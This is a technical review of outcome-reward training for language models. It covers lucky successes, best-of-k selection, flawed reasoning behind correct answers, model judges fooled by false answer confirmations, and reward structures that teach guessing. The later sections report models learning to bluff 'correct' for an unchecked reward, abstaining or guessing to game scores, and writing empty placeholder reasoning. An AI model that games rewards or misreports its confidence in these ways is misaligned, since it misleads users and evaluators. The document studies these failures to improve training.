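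The 2025 analysis also shows that the original method, upside-down learning, reaches the best policy in a deterministic environment and stays close to it if the environment is only slightly random. When the method is repeated endlessly, the proofs cover certain special cases and a version that always mixes in some random actions. In a more random environment, a tiny change in the probabilities can make performance jump. The result for slightly random environments may explain why the method did well on benchmarks with little randomness despite having no general guarantee.

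Developers can make matters worse by replaying high-return trajectories more often, a common way to speed up learning. According to the same paper, this backfires when high returns are rare even with the best play, moderate returns are easy to get, and attempts at a high return often end in a very low one. But if the only returns are 0 and 1, the same preference can help, because it gradually removes the attempts that missed their goal.

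### Conditioning on what the agent controls

To fix this, Paster and colleagues propose labelling each trajectory with the average return of similar behaviour instead of its own return. In the gambling environment, every trajectory containing the gamble that returns −2.5 on average would be labelled −2.5, including the winning ones. Only trajectories with the safe action would be labelled 1, so a model asked for a return of 1 would always choose that action.

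The difficulty is deciding which trajectories count as similar when they consist of hundreds of steps. ESPER does this in three stages:

1. One network sorts the trajectories into groups, while a second network uses the group labels to help predict what the environment will do next. Training penalizes the first network whenever its labels help the second, which discourages it from grouping trajectories by luck. It must still produce labels that help predict the agent's actions, or it could put everything in one group.
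2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The model learns to predict actions from the situation and this average.

The method rests on a theorem that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing that outcome gives no extra information about how the environment will respond to the model's actions. "Took the gamble" meets this condition, but "won the gamble" doesn't, because it reveals how the gamble came out.

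On the three test tasks, ESPER also came much closer to the returns that users requested. On ordinary deterministic benchmarks, it performed about as well as Decision Transformer. But it needs a good predictor of the environment, and it trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable. Different runs may also group trajectories differently.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) take the idea further in *Dichotomy of Control*. In their example, one action has a 1% chance of leading to a return of 100, while another always earns 10. A return-conditioned model asked for 100 chooses the first action and averages 1. They criticise ESPER for overlooking randomness in the rewards and for mixing two different behaviours that have the same average return.

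Their method gives each trajectory a learned code for what the agent went on to do. A penalty removes from the code any information about random rewards or events that the agent couldn't have foreseen. A separate network estimates the average return for each code. Before acting, the agent samples many codes and follows the one with the highest estimate, so it compares average returns instead of single results.

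Yang and colleagues proved that these estimates match the returns the agent will get if training is perfect and the data reflect the real environment. They also tested a version of the example in which the good action is rare and both actions produce equally many successes. Return-conditioned learning and copying the successes both left the model equally likely to choose either action, whereas the new method found the better one. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the new method's advantage was largest when the training data came from a poor player. The method still can't combine the good parts of different trajectories.

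*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) extends the problem to games with opponents, where a high return may only mean that the opponent played badly. An earlier method addresses this by labeling each action with the return it would earn against the strongest possible reply. That label is accurate only if the game itself involves no chance, which rules out most card and dice games.

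### Copying the best attempts of language-model agents

Russo notes that successful trajectories in a random environment contain lucky events, which a model can't reproduce by copying the actions. This problem doesn't arise when a language model only writes text, as when it answers a maths question, because its environment is deterministic and each word it writes is just added to the text. The failures in this section therefore apply most directly to agents that trade, negotiate, browse changing websites or use unreliable tools.

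Plain filtering on success or failure is fairly safe for such agents, for the reasons given in the previous section. The danger grows when a developer runs an agent several times on each task and keeps the highest-scoring attempt. Suppose the agent chooses between the safe action and the gamble, taking each half the time.

| Attempts per task | Share of kept attempts that gambled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
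| 8 | 34% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 32 | 81% |

With eight attempts, keeping the best one discourages gambling, because usually no gamble wins and a safe attempt scores highest. With 32 attempts, at least one gamble usually wins, so the agent learns to gamble more. Using more computing power to generate attempts makes the training data worse here, even though the average score of the kept attempts rises.

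A simple correction is to group the attempts by method and copy from the method with the best average score, as ESPER does automatically. This requires enough attempts per method for the averages to be reliable. Attempts at long tasks may also differ in so many ways that no two clearly used the same method.

### Training for the best of several attempts

Some developers deliberately train a model to produce one good answer in several tries. This makes sense when a program can check the answers and pick out a correct one. The usual measure is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

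$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

On any one prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, this objective doesn't encourage gambling, because the only way to raise pass@$k$ is to raise $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) show in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that the update for pass@$k$ points in the same direction as the ordinary update and is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as large.

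That factor does change which prompts matter. With eight attempts, it is about 3.8 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that pass@$k$ training concentrates on problems the model hasn't mastered, while ordinary training concentrates on those of medium difficulty.

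Earlier studies found that pass@$k$ training sometimes lowers the success rate of a single attempt. Barakat and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's parameters being shared across prompts. An update that helps with hard prompts may hurt performance on easier ones, and pass@$k$ training gives the hard prompts more weight. The drop matters whenever a user can make only one attempt or has no reliable way to check several.

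The extra weight may also increase the influence of luck, because successes on hard prompts with guessable answers are the most likely to be lucky. Barakat and colleagues don't examine this.

Graded scores change the picture, because the objective becomes the average of the highest score among $k$ attempts, known as max@$k$. Eight safe attempts always have a highest score of 1. Eight gambles have an average highest score of

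$$5 \times (1 - 0.9^8) \approx 2.85$$

Max@8 training therefore favours a model that mostly gambles. This isn't outcome bias if the user will run eight attempts and keep the best, as when searching for a faster program. It becomes a serious problem if the user later runs the model only once, because a single gamble scores 0.5 on average. It is also a problem if all eight attempts have real consequences, as with a trading agent, which can't keep the profit from its best attempt and cancel the losses from the rest.

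Max@$k$ training also makes it harder to assign credit accurately. If a developer rewards all $k$ attempts with the highest score among them, poor attempts get the same reward as the best one. *RSPO* (2025) calls this "hitchhiking" and proposes a method to address it. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that earlier methods can overestimate advantages, and corrects the estimates so that they average zero.

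### Promoting the best of many variants

Developers also select among whole systems. They may test 20 prompts, training runs or versions of an agent's software and keep the one with the highest score. Even if all 20 are equally good, one will score highest by chance.

Suppose each variant solves 50% of tasks in the long run and the test has 500 tasks. The standard deviation of a variant's score is then

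$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 54%, although it would solve only 50% of a fresh set of tasks. The table shows by how many percentage points the winner's score overstates its ability.

| Number of equal variants | 500 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
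|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

The overstatement is smaller if the variants tend to solve the same tasks, because their scores then rise and fall together. A correlation of 0.5 between scores would reduce it from 4.2 points to about 3.

Selection is still worthwhile if the variants' true success rates differ. Suppose those rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 would then score about 5.6 points above the average variant, but only roughly 2.5 of those points would be real improvement, and the other 3.1 would be luck.

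A mixture of steady and erratic variants is more worrying. Suppose ten variants have a true solve rate of 50% on every run, while another ten average 48% but have a true rate that varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top score would be about 53% among the steady variants and about 56% among the erratic ones. The developer would usually promote an erratic variant, which is worse on average and less predictable, and so make the same mistake as copying only the winning gambles.

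Automated systems can repeat the selection many times without anyone looking at the results, so a lucky run can get a change accepted. Wei and others described this risk. Luck can also block progress if the system compares new variants with the winner's old score. If the winner scored 54% by luck, a new variant with a true success rate of 52% has only about a one-in-six chance of beating that score on a 500-task test, even though it is better than the current version.

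The remedy for both errors is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and then retest it on fresh ones. The current version should be tested on the fresh tasks too, so that neither score is inflated by selection. For erratic variants, the second test should include several separate runs, because a single run, even with more tasks, would not show how much results vary between runs.

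## How often do language models reach right answers through flawed reasoning?

The lucky share calculated in the first section depends on how many right answers come from unsound attempts. This is hard to measure because a program can easily check an answer but usually can't check the reasoning behind it. Published estimates of how many right answers rest on flawed reasoning range from about 1% to 69%. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, and much of the rest comes from what researchers count as a flaw. Many of the flaws also don't mean that the model reached the right answer by luck.

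### How researchers check reasoning

People who know the subject can read each solution, but they are slow and often disagree. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had six annotators mark the same 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% on which step went wrong first.

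Annotators also need a rule for what counts as a flaw. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement, even in a line of thought the model later dropped, but not a skipped proof. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead ignored mistakes that the model later corrected and counted general claims that it never proved.

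Model judges are much cheaper, but they tend to fill in missing steps in an argument. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model concluded "controlled" from the facts "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. The model judges accepted the step, although a formal proof checker rejected it.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested judges more systematically by damaging 720 correct maths solutions. The table shows how often three judges approved each version.

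| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution, final answer right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The changed number made no measurable difference to the judges, so their ability to detect that kind of error was roughly zero. Two of them were also more forgiving of a wrong answer when the reasoning repeated that answer. However, one altered number may be a harmless slip, and the researchers didn't check by hand whether each edit affected later steps.

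Yeadon and colleagues found that how often a judge flags errors in a solution's reasoning depends heavily on which answer it is told is correct. They took 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers and varied only the answer that the prompt gave as correct. When the prompt gave the solution's wrong answer, seven judges flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when it gave the true answer, and 39 points less often than when it gave none. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate judge when given no answer, went from flagging 83% of these solutions under that condition to 19% when given the wrong answer.

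This is close to the test of outcome bias proposed in the section on AI judges. Part of the effect is reasonable, since a trusted report that the answer is right is evidence that the reasoning is right too. But in 177 cases, a judge had pinpointed the first error without seeing a reference answer. Given the false confirmation, it passed 55% of those solutions, compared with 1% when it saw the true answer.

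Judges can also be too strict. Mang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a detailed list of faults to look for and compared its verdicts with human ones on 859 solutions that reached the right answer. It missed 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 that people considered sound. By its verdicts, 45% of the solutions were flawed, compared with 35% by the human ones.

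Another approach is to cut the written reasoning short or corrupt a step and see whether the answer changes. Researchers expect it to change if the model uses its reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that such tests can largely measure where the answer appears in the text. Worked solutions often end with a line that states the answer, and a model tends to follow that line. When Garcia removed only this line from simple maths solutions, a small Qwen model's sensitivity to corruption near the end fell about 19-fold. These tests also can't show whether the reasoning is sound, because a model can depend on a bad step as easily as on a good one.

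### Six kinds of flawed-but-correct solution

Mang and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained with an outcome-based reward, on four sets of maths problems. Human annotators judged the reasoning flawed in 152 (38%) of the 403 solutions that reached the right answer, though the paper's breakdown of flaws by type has only 131 entries.

| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero, and $x$ turns out to be 2 |
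| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Checks that $n^2 + n$ is even for $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then declares it true for all $n$ |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writes several confused steps, then suddenly the correct $x = 1003$ |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest possible one is |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ |

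These flaws vary widely in seriousness. A teacher might take off a mark for the unchecked division, but the method is basically right. Cancelling the sixes is nonsense that gives the wrong answer for almost any other fraction. Neglected preconditions and outcome irrelevance, which are often minor, account for 49 of the 131 entries.

The researchers also tested four leading models from 2025 on 32 questions, with one attempt at each, and had human annotators check the reasoning behind the right answers. GPT-5 had flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The researchers had chosen questions that the small model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always through flawed reasoning, so these figures are not general error rates. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because the model often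 left out steps that the annotators needed to see.

### How common are the flaws in newer models?

The best recent evidence comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. They excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. The models produced 154 right answers in total, and 24 of these contained a false step. In 22 of the 24, the error didn't undermine the answer, because the model repaired or abandoned the false step, the error was in a side remark, or the answer didn't depend on the exact number.

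Only two solutions lacked a valid argument. One question asked in part whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that the *amplitude* goes down and answered "down", which was correct because the frequency also goes down.

The table sets this result beside other estimates, including one for three small models from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026).

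| Study | Models | Who judged | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Three with 7–8 billion parameters | Automatic score | 50–69% |
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B after outcome training | People | 38% |
| Taşaltı and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Model judge | 38% |
| Taşaltı and colleagues | Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 | Same judge | 5% |
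| Yeadon and colleagues, any false step | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | People and models | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, no valid argument | Same models | People and models | 1% |

The rates seem to be falling as models improve, but the rows use different questions and definitions. The drop from 38% to 5% is the best comparison because the judge and the problems stayed the same. But some of that drop could come from newer models writing more convincing solutions, since the judge missed the planted errors. The physics figures may be slightly low, because the people who set the final labels knew the correct answers and could have overlooked subtle errors in solutions with correct answers.

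How many of coding agents' successes count as flawed depends heavily on the definition, and practically all of them do if one false claim is enough. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), a model checked 76,537 pieces of agents' reasoning about their tasks and judged 11% of them false. All 40 trajectories in a manual check contained at least one false claim. Newer DeepSeek and Qwen models solved more tasks than their predecessors but made 60% and 130% more false claims, respectively, possibly because they reasoned at greater length about harder questions.

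### Are these successes luck?

A success is lucky if it comes from a method that usually fails. Many solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are not lucky in this sense. For example, dividing without checking for zero usually works, and so does generalizing from a few cases, at least on competition problems with neat patterns.

Some successes are clearly accidental. In one problem from Mang and colleagues, a process moves a point in three steps, and the model has to undo six rounds of it. The model mistook each step for a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. It still got the right answer because every two rounds of this process return the point to where it started. This mistake would earn the reward every time on this problem, even though it would fail on most similar ones.

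Miracle steps need a different explanation, because nothing in the written solution leads to the answer. The researchers made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. Many of the problems came from AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right answer about 6% of the time. The model therefore clearly had some access to the answer before it wrote anything.

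Mang and colleagues think memorization during the model's original training probably contributes. They doubt that the problems were simply easy, since the model usually failed the competition-level ones even when it reasoned. But an answer can be among the model's top 64 candidates without the model recalling it with certainty. For a problem with the answer 809, the candidates also included 1012, 675, 808 and 506. The difference between 83% and 63% is also fragile. If the probe covered the 21 miracle steps in the table of types, the difference amounts to about four problems.

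The model may also work out part of the answer internally without writing it down, which would make the written solution a poor record of a method that may be good. The probe can't distinguish this from memory, though either would be more reliable than chance.

Recalling the right answer earns the reward every time because the question never changes, and the same is true of picking B on a question where B is correct. More attempts therefore strengthen the habit.

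Recall can even earn more reward than sound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a question use a sound method but reach the right answer only 70% of the time, because long derivations contain slips. The other half reason incorrectly and then give a recalled answer, which is right 95% of the time. Under the GRPO formulas given earlier, the sound attempts get an average advantage of −0.33 and the others +0.33. Training then favours recall, which will be useless on a question whose answer the model has never seen.

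### Does outcome training improve reasoning?

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches models new reasoning depends partly on how many right answers are accidental. In 2025, Yue and others reported that trained models beat their starting versions on a single attempt, but the starting versions caught up when both had many attempts. They concluded that training only makes a model use its existing reasoning more often.

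Wen and colleagues suspected that accidental answers explain the catch-up. A model that guessed AIME answers blindly would be right once in a thousand attempts, which gives it a 64% chance of at least one right answer in 1,024. They therefore proposed CoT-Pass@$K$ ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning), which counts an attempt only if its answer is right and a model judge approves its reasoning. If $D$ of $G$ sampled attempts meet both conditions, then

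$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

This is the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts drawn from the sample meets both conditions.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that had gone through RLVR. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained version scored clearly higher on CoT-Pass@$K$ for every $K$ up to 1,024, although the starting version caught up on ordinary pass@$K$. In one of its accidental successes, the starting version got the correct answer of 480 after assuming that a rhombus was a square and putting its centre on a curve, when the problem placed the centre elsewhere.

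The advantage was less clear on two easier maths benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, CoT-Pass@$K$ on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps.

The main weakness of this evidence is the judge, R1-distill, which approved 71% of solutions with an altered final answer in the test by Taşaltı and colleagues. CoT-Pass@$K$ also needs only one approved solution per question, so at large $K$ a single mistaken approval can make a question count as solved. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by judging each solution three times, and the trained model still scored highly when all three verdicts had to be positive. But the same judge may miss the same errors each time.

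Taşaltı and colleagues found that the metric separates older models from newer ones. With 64 attempts, requiring the judge's approval lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for newer ones. Several judges gave similar results for the older models, perhaps because faults like the square rhombus are easy to spot. Wen and colleagues' result therefore probably reflects a real reduction in obvious faults. It is weaker evidence about subtle faults, which training could leave in place or increase without the judge detecting them.

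### Does the model use what it writes?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two other properties of reasoning. *Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) indicates how much the model's answer depends on what it wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token (a word or part of one) and recorded the probability $p_k$ that the model would give its eventual answer after $k$ tokens. With $T$ tokens in total,

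$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. If the model gives its answer a 90% probability throughout the text, CIR is zero because the reasoning didn't change it. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the text and 90% for the second, CIR is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms). Garcia's objection could apply here because the definition doesn't remove the answer from the reasoning, so a model might score well just by stating its answer late.

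*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) indicates whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers deleted the final answer from the text and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. This test can pass reasoning that skips steps, but it can fail a concise solution that doesn't repeat the numbers in the question.

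Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on each of 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

This is probably because the models didn't need written reasoning for many of these puzzles. The researchers trained another copy of the model to answer directly. On puzzles where CIR and SR had both ended up low, the copy that reasoned was about 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On the other puzzles, it was 18 points more accurate.

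### How far do the two studies conflict?

Wen's and Yu's findings conflict less than they seem to, because soundness and causal importance are different properties. A model that settles on an answer immediately and then writes a correct proof has sound reasoning but a CIR near zero. If a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, and its answer depends on that step, its reasoning is unsound but its CIR is high.

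The models and tasks also differed. Wen and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model on maths, while Yu and colleagues mostly tested much smaller models on puzzles. But both studies found improvement on difficult maths. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%.

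Wen and colleagues' theorem may help explain the difference, since it relies on the assumption that sound attempts succeed more often than unsound ones. If a model can solve a puzzle without useful written reasoning, good and bad reasoning earn about the same reward, so training creates little pressure to improve the reasoning.

*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) also found that the effect depends on the task. On a scheduling problem, the chance of finding the exact correct schedule at least once in 256 attempts rose from 14% to 64% with training. On a problem about increasing sequences of numbers, rewarding only the answer soon made the model stop writing out its reasoning. Its answers became more consistent, but it remained poor at producing the sequence behind them.

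Researchers still disagree about how far the maths results generalize. Wen and colleagues present better reasoning as a natural effect of RLVR, with some exceptions. Results on the 40 puzzles suggest that the exceptions are common, at least in small models, so higher accuracy after outcome training is not good evidence that a model's written reasoning has improved.

### Making written reasoning more useful

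Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to train the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini, before starting RLVR. This reasoning covered eight kinds of puzzle on which CIR and SR had been close to zero, and it left out the final answers. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

| Worked examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
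| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with larger sets of examples. The examples also showed the model how to solve the puzzles, so this gain doesn't prove that answers improve when the reasoning has more causal influence on them.

The other remedy needs no worked examples. The researchers added each attempt's CIR or SR score to its ordinary reward:

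$$\text{reward} = \text{outcome reward} + \text{CIR or SR}$$

Rewarding either property generally improved both, while final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could try to raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed the copies before scoring. The extra reward contains no information about how to solve the puzzles, so it did not reliably improve accuracy on those the model could hardly ever solve.

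Neither score measures whether the steps are valid. A model that reached 1/4 by cancelling the sixes could earn the outcome reward and score well on both CIR and SR, because its answer depends on that step, which a reader can easily follow.

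## Does right-or-wrong scoring teach models to guess?

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right. GRPO passes this incentive on to the model because it gives "I don't know" the same advantage as a wrong answer.

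Some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, deter guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If the deduction is $t/(1-t)$ and the model is right with probability $q$, answering earns on average

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $q$ is above $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
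|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to explain why models keep producing plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. They trace these to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

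That argument is mainly about benchmarks, which developers use to choose between models and training methods, but there is also evidence about training itself. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Song and others in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable maths problems. Adding such problems to the training set and rewarding models for refusing them restored the refusals.

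*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The comparison shows how accuracy scores favour guessing.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the table therefore came from declining to answer, not from knowing less.

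### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but still far too few. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored worse than a model that never answers.

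Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the penalty for errors. They barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was right. A high abstention rate alone therefore isn't evidence that a model is basing its decision to abstain on how likely it is to be right.

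Training can teach a model to follow the confidence threshold, but standard GRPO makes this difficult. Wu and others had tried putting a random threshold in each prompt and applying the matching penalty, but their model ignored it. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced this to how GRPO normalizes rewards. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" in six of eight attempts at a question and is wrong in the other two. Each wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is also nine times as large at 0.9, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.73 in both cases. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups are rare.

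He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards down at high thresholds to keep training stable. With these changes, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. The method worked worst on obscure facts. On one benchmark of such facts, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model could answer only 8% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points.

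### When does bluffing beat trying?

A penalty works only if the grader can recognise a wrong answer. Bottman and Oblomkov look at answers that a grader can't always check. In their example, a model must say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can test. If it answers "correct", the grader can't confirm this, since passing some tests doesn't prove that the function is right.

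Their reward pays $b$ for "correct", unchecked, and $r$ for "buggy" with a counterexample that works. If the model finds a working counterexample at rate $p$, then on a buggy program an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, while the bluff earns $b$ every time. Honesty should therefore survive training if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles instead of code. The model received some facts and rules and had to say whether a goal followed from them. Answering yes earned a reward of $b$, even without a valid proof. Answering no earned $r$ if the model also gave a complete and valid list of everything that does follow. The main starting model, with 3 billion parameters, produced a valid list 77% of the time, so with $b = 1$ the threshold is $r \approx 1.30$. Honesty here means the share of unsolvable puzzles that the model says are unsolvable.

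The researchers tested seven combinations of model and task, and no run that started above the threshold had collapsed into bluffing by the end. For runs that started below it, the outcome depended on whether improvement could increase the reward.

### Why a lottery with the same average pay fails

To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov built a control they call a lottery. It does not use the list and gives a reward of $r$ at random for any honest verdict, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate. At the start of training, an honest attempt has the same expected reward under the lottery as under the checker.

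| Starting $pr/b$ | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | Both runs stayed honest | The one run stayed honest |
| 0.95 | All four runs recovered, to 68–85% honest | All four collapsed |
| 0.93 | One of two runs survived | The one run collapsed |
| 0.92, harder puzzles | Three runs ended 20–47% honest | Three runs ended at 0–0.2% |

At a ratio of 0.95, a model needs valid lists about 81% of the time for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing, and this one started at 77%. Bluffing therefore earned more at first, and honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in the four checked runs. But the checker rewarded only valid lists, so the remaining attempts improved. The success rate rose to 86–87%, which lifted the ratio to about 1.06, and honest answers began to earn more reward than bluffs. By the end, the share of attempts that were valid had risen 12 percentage points. About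 11 of those points came from writing better lists, and only about one from giving up on the harder puzzles.

The lottery can't produce this recovery because it gives valid and invalid lists the same average reward. Its discrimination is therefore zero, like that of the coin-flip rewards in mathematics, and a model that learned to write perfect lists would get no more reward than before. Two rewards can have the same average and an equal amount of luck in the first batch even though the model can learn from only one of them.

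GRPO can improve only the attempts that a model still makes, so the collapse is permanent if bluffs replace honest attempts before the success rate passes the break-even point. At a ratio of 0.80, no checked run recovered. However, the collapsed models could still tell solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones. A simple classifier fitted to the starting model's internal activations still ranked a solvable puzzle above an unsolvable one 92% to 99% of the time.

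### The early dip and the ceiling

Honesty can also fall at first, even when it earns more reward than bluffing. Learning to answer "correct" on correct programs makes the model more likely to give that answer on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov show that a training step increases honesty only if $pr/b$ is above $1 + \kappa$, where $\kappa$ measures this effect and $p$ now gives more weight to items the model still answers inconsistently. The effect fades as the model masters the correct programs. In puzzle runs that started at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty dropped from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to 94–98%. On code at 1.25, it dropped almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A developer who looked only at the early steps could easily conclude that the reward was teaching the model to bluff.

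Raising the reward for honesty helps only up to a point, because too high a reward teaches models to report bugs in correct programs. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, they did so for only 45% and 52%. The researchers suggest starting with a high reward and the checker on, then lowering the reward once the model has improved. On the harder puzzles at 0.92, models that started this way ended up 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for those that didn't.

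The same threshold applies when wrong answers are penalized, except that "I don't know" is now the option with a guaranteed reward. Adding the penalty $\lambda$ to every reward leaves the incentives unchanged and makes abstaining worth $\lambda$, a right answer $1+\lambda$ and a wrong answer 0. With a penalty of 3, answering earns a higher average reward than abstaining only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. A penalty that suits an exam may therefore be too harsh early in training, because a model that starts out 70% accurate could learn to abstain on everything, including questions it would soon have been able to answer.

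These models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results away from 0.95 come from only one or two runs. The general comparison of $pr$ with $b$ seems likely to hold for larger models, but the band in which a run can recover may be wider or narrower.
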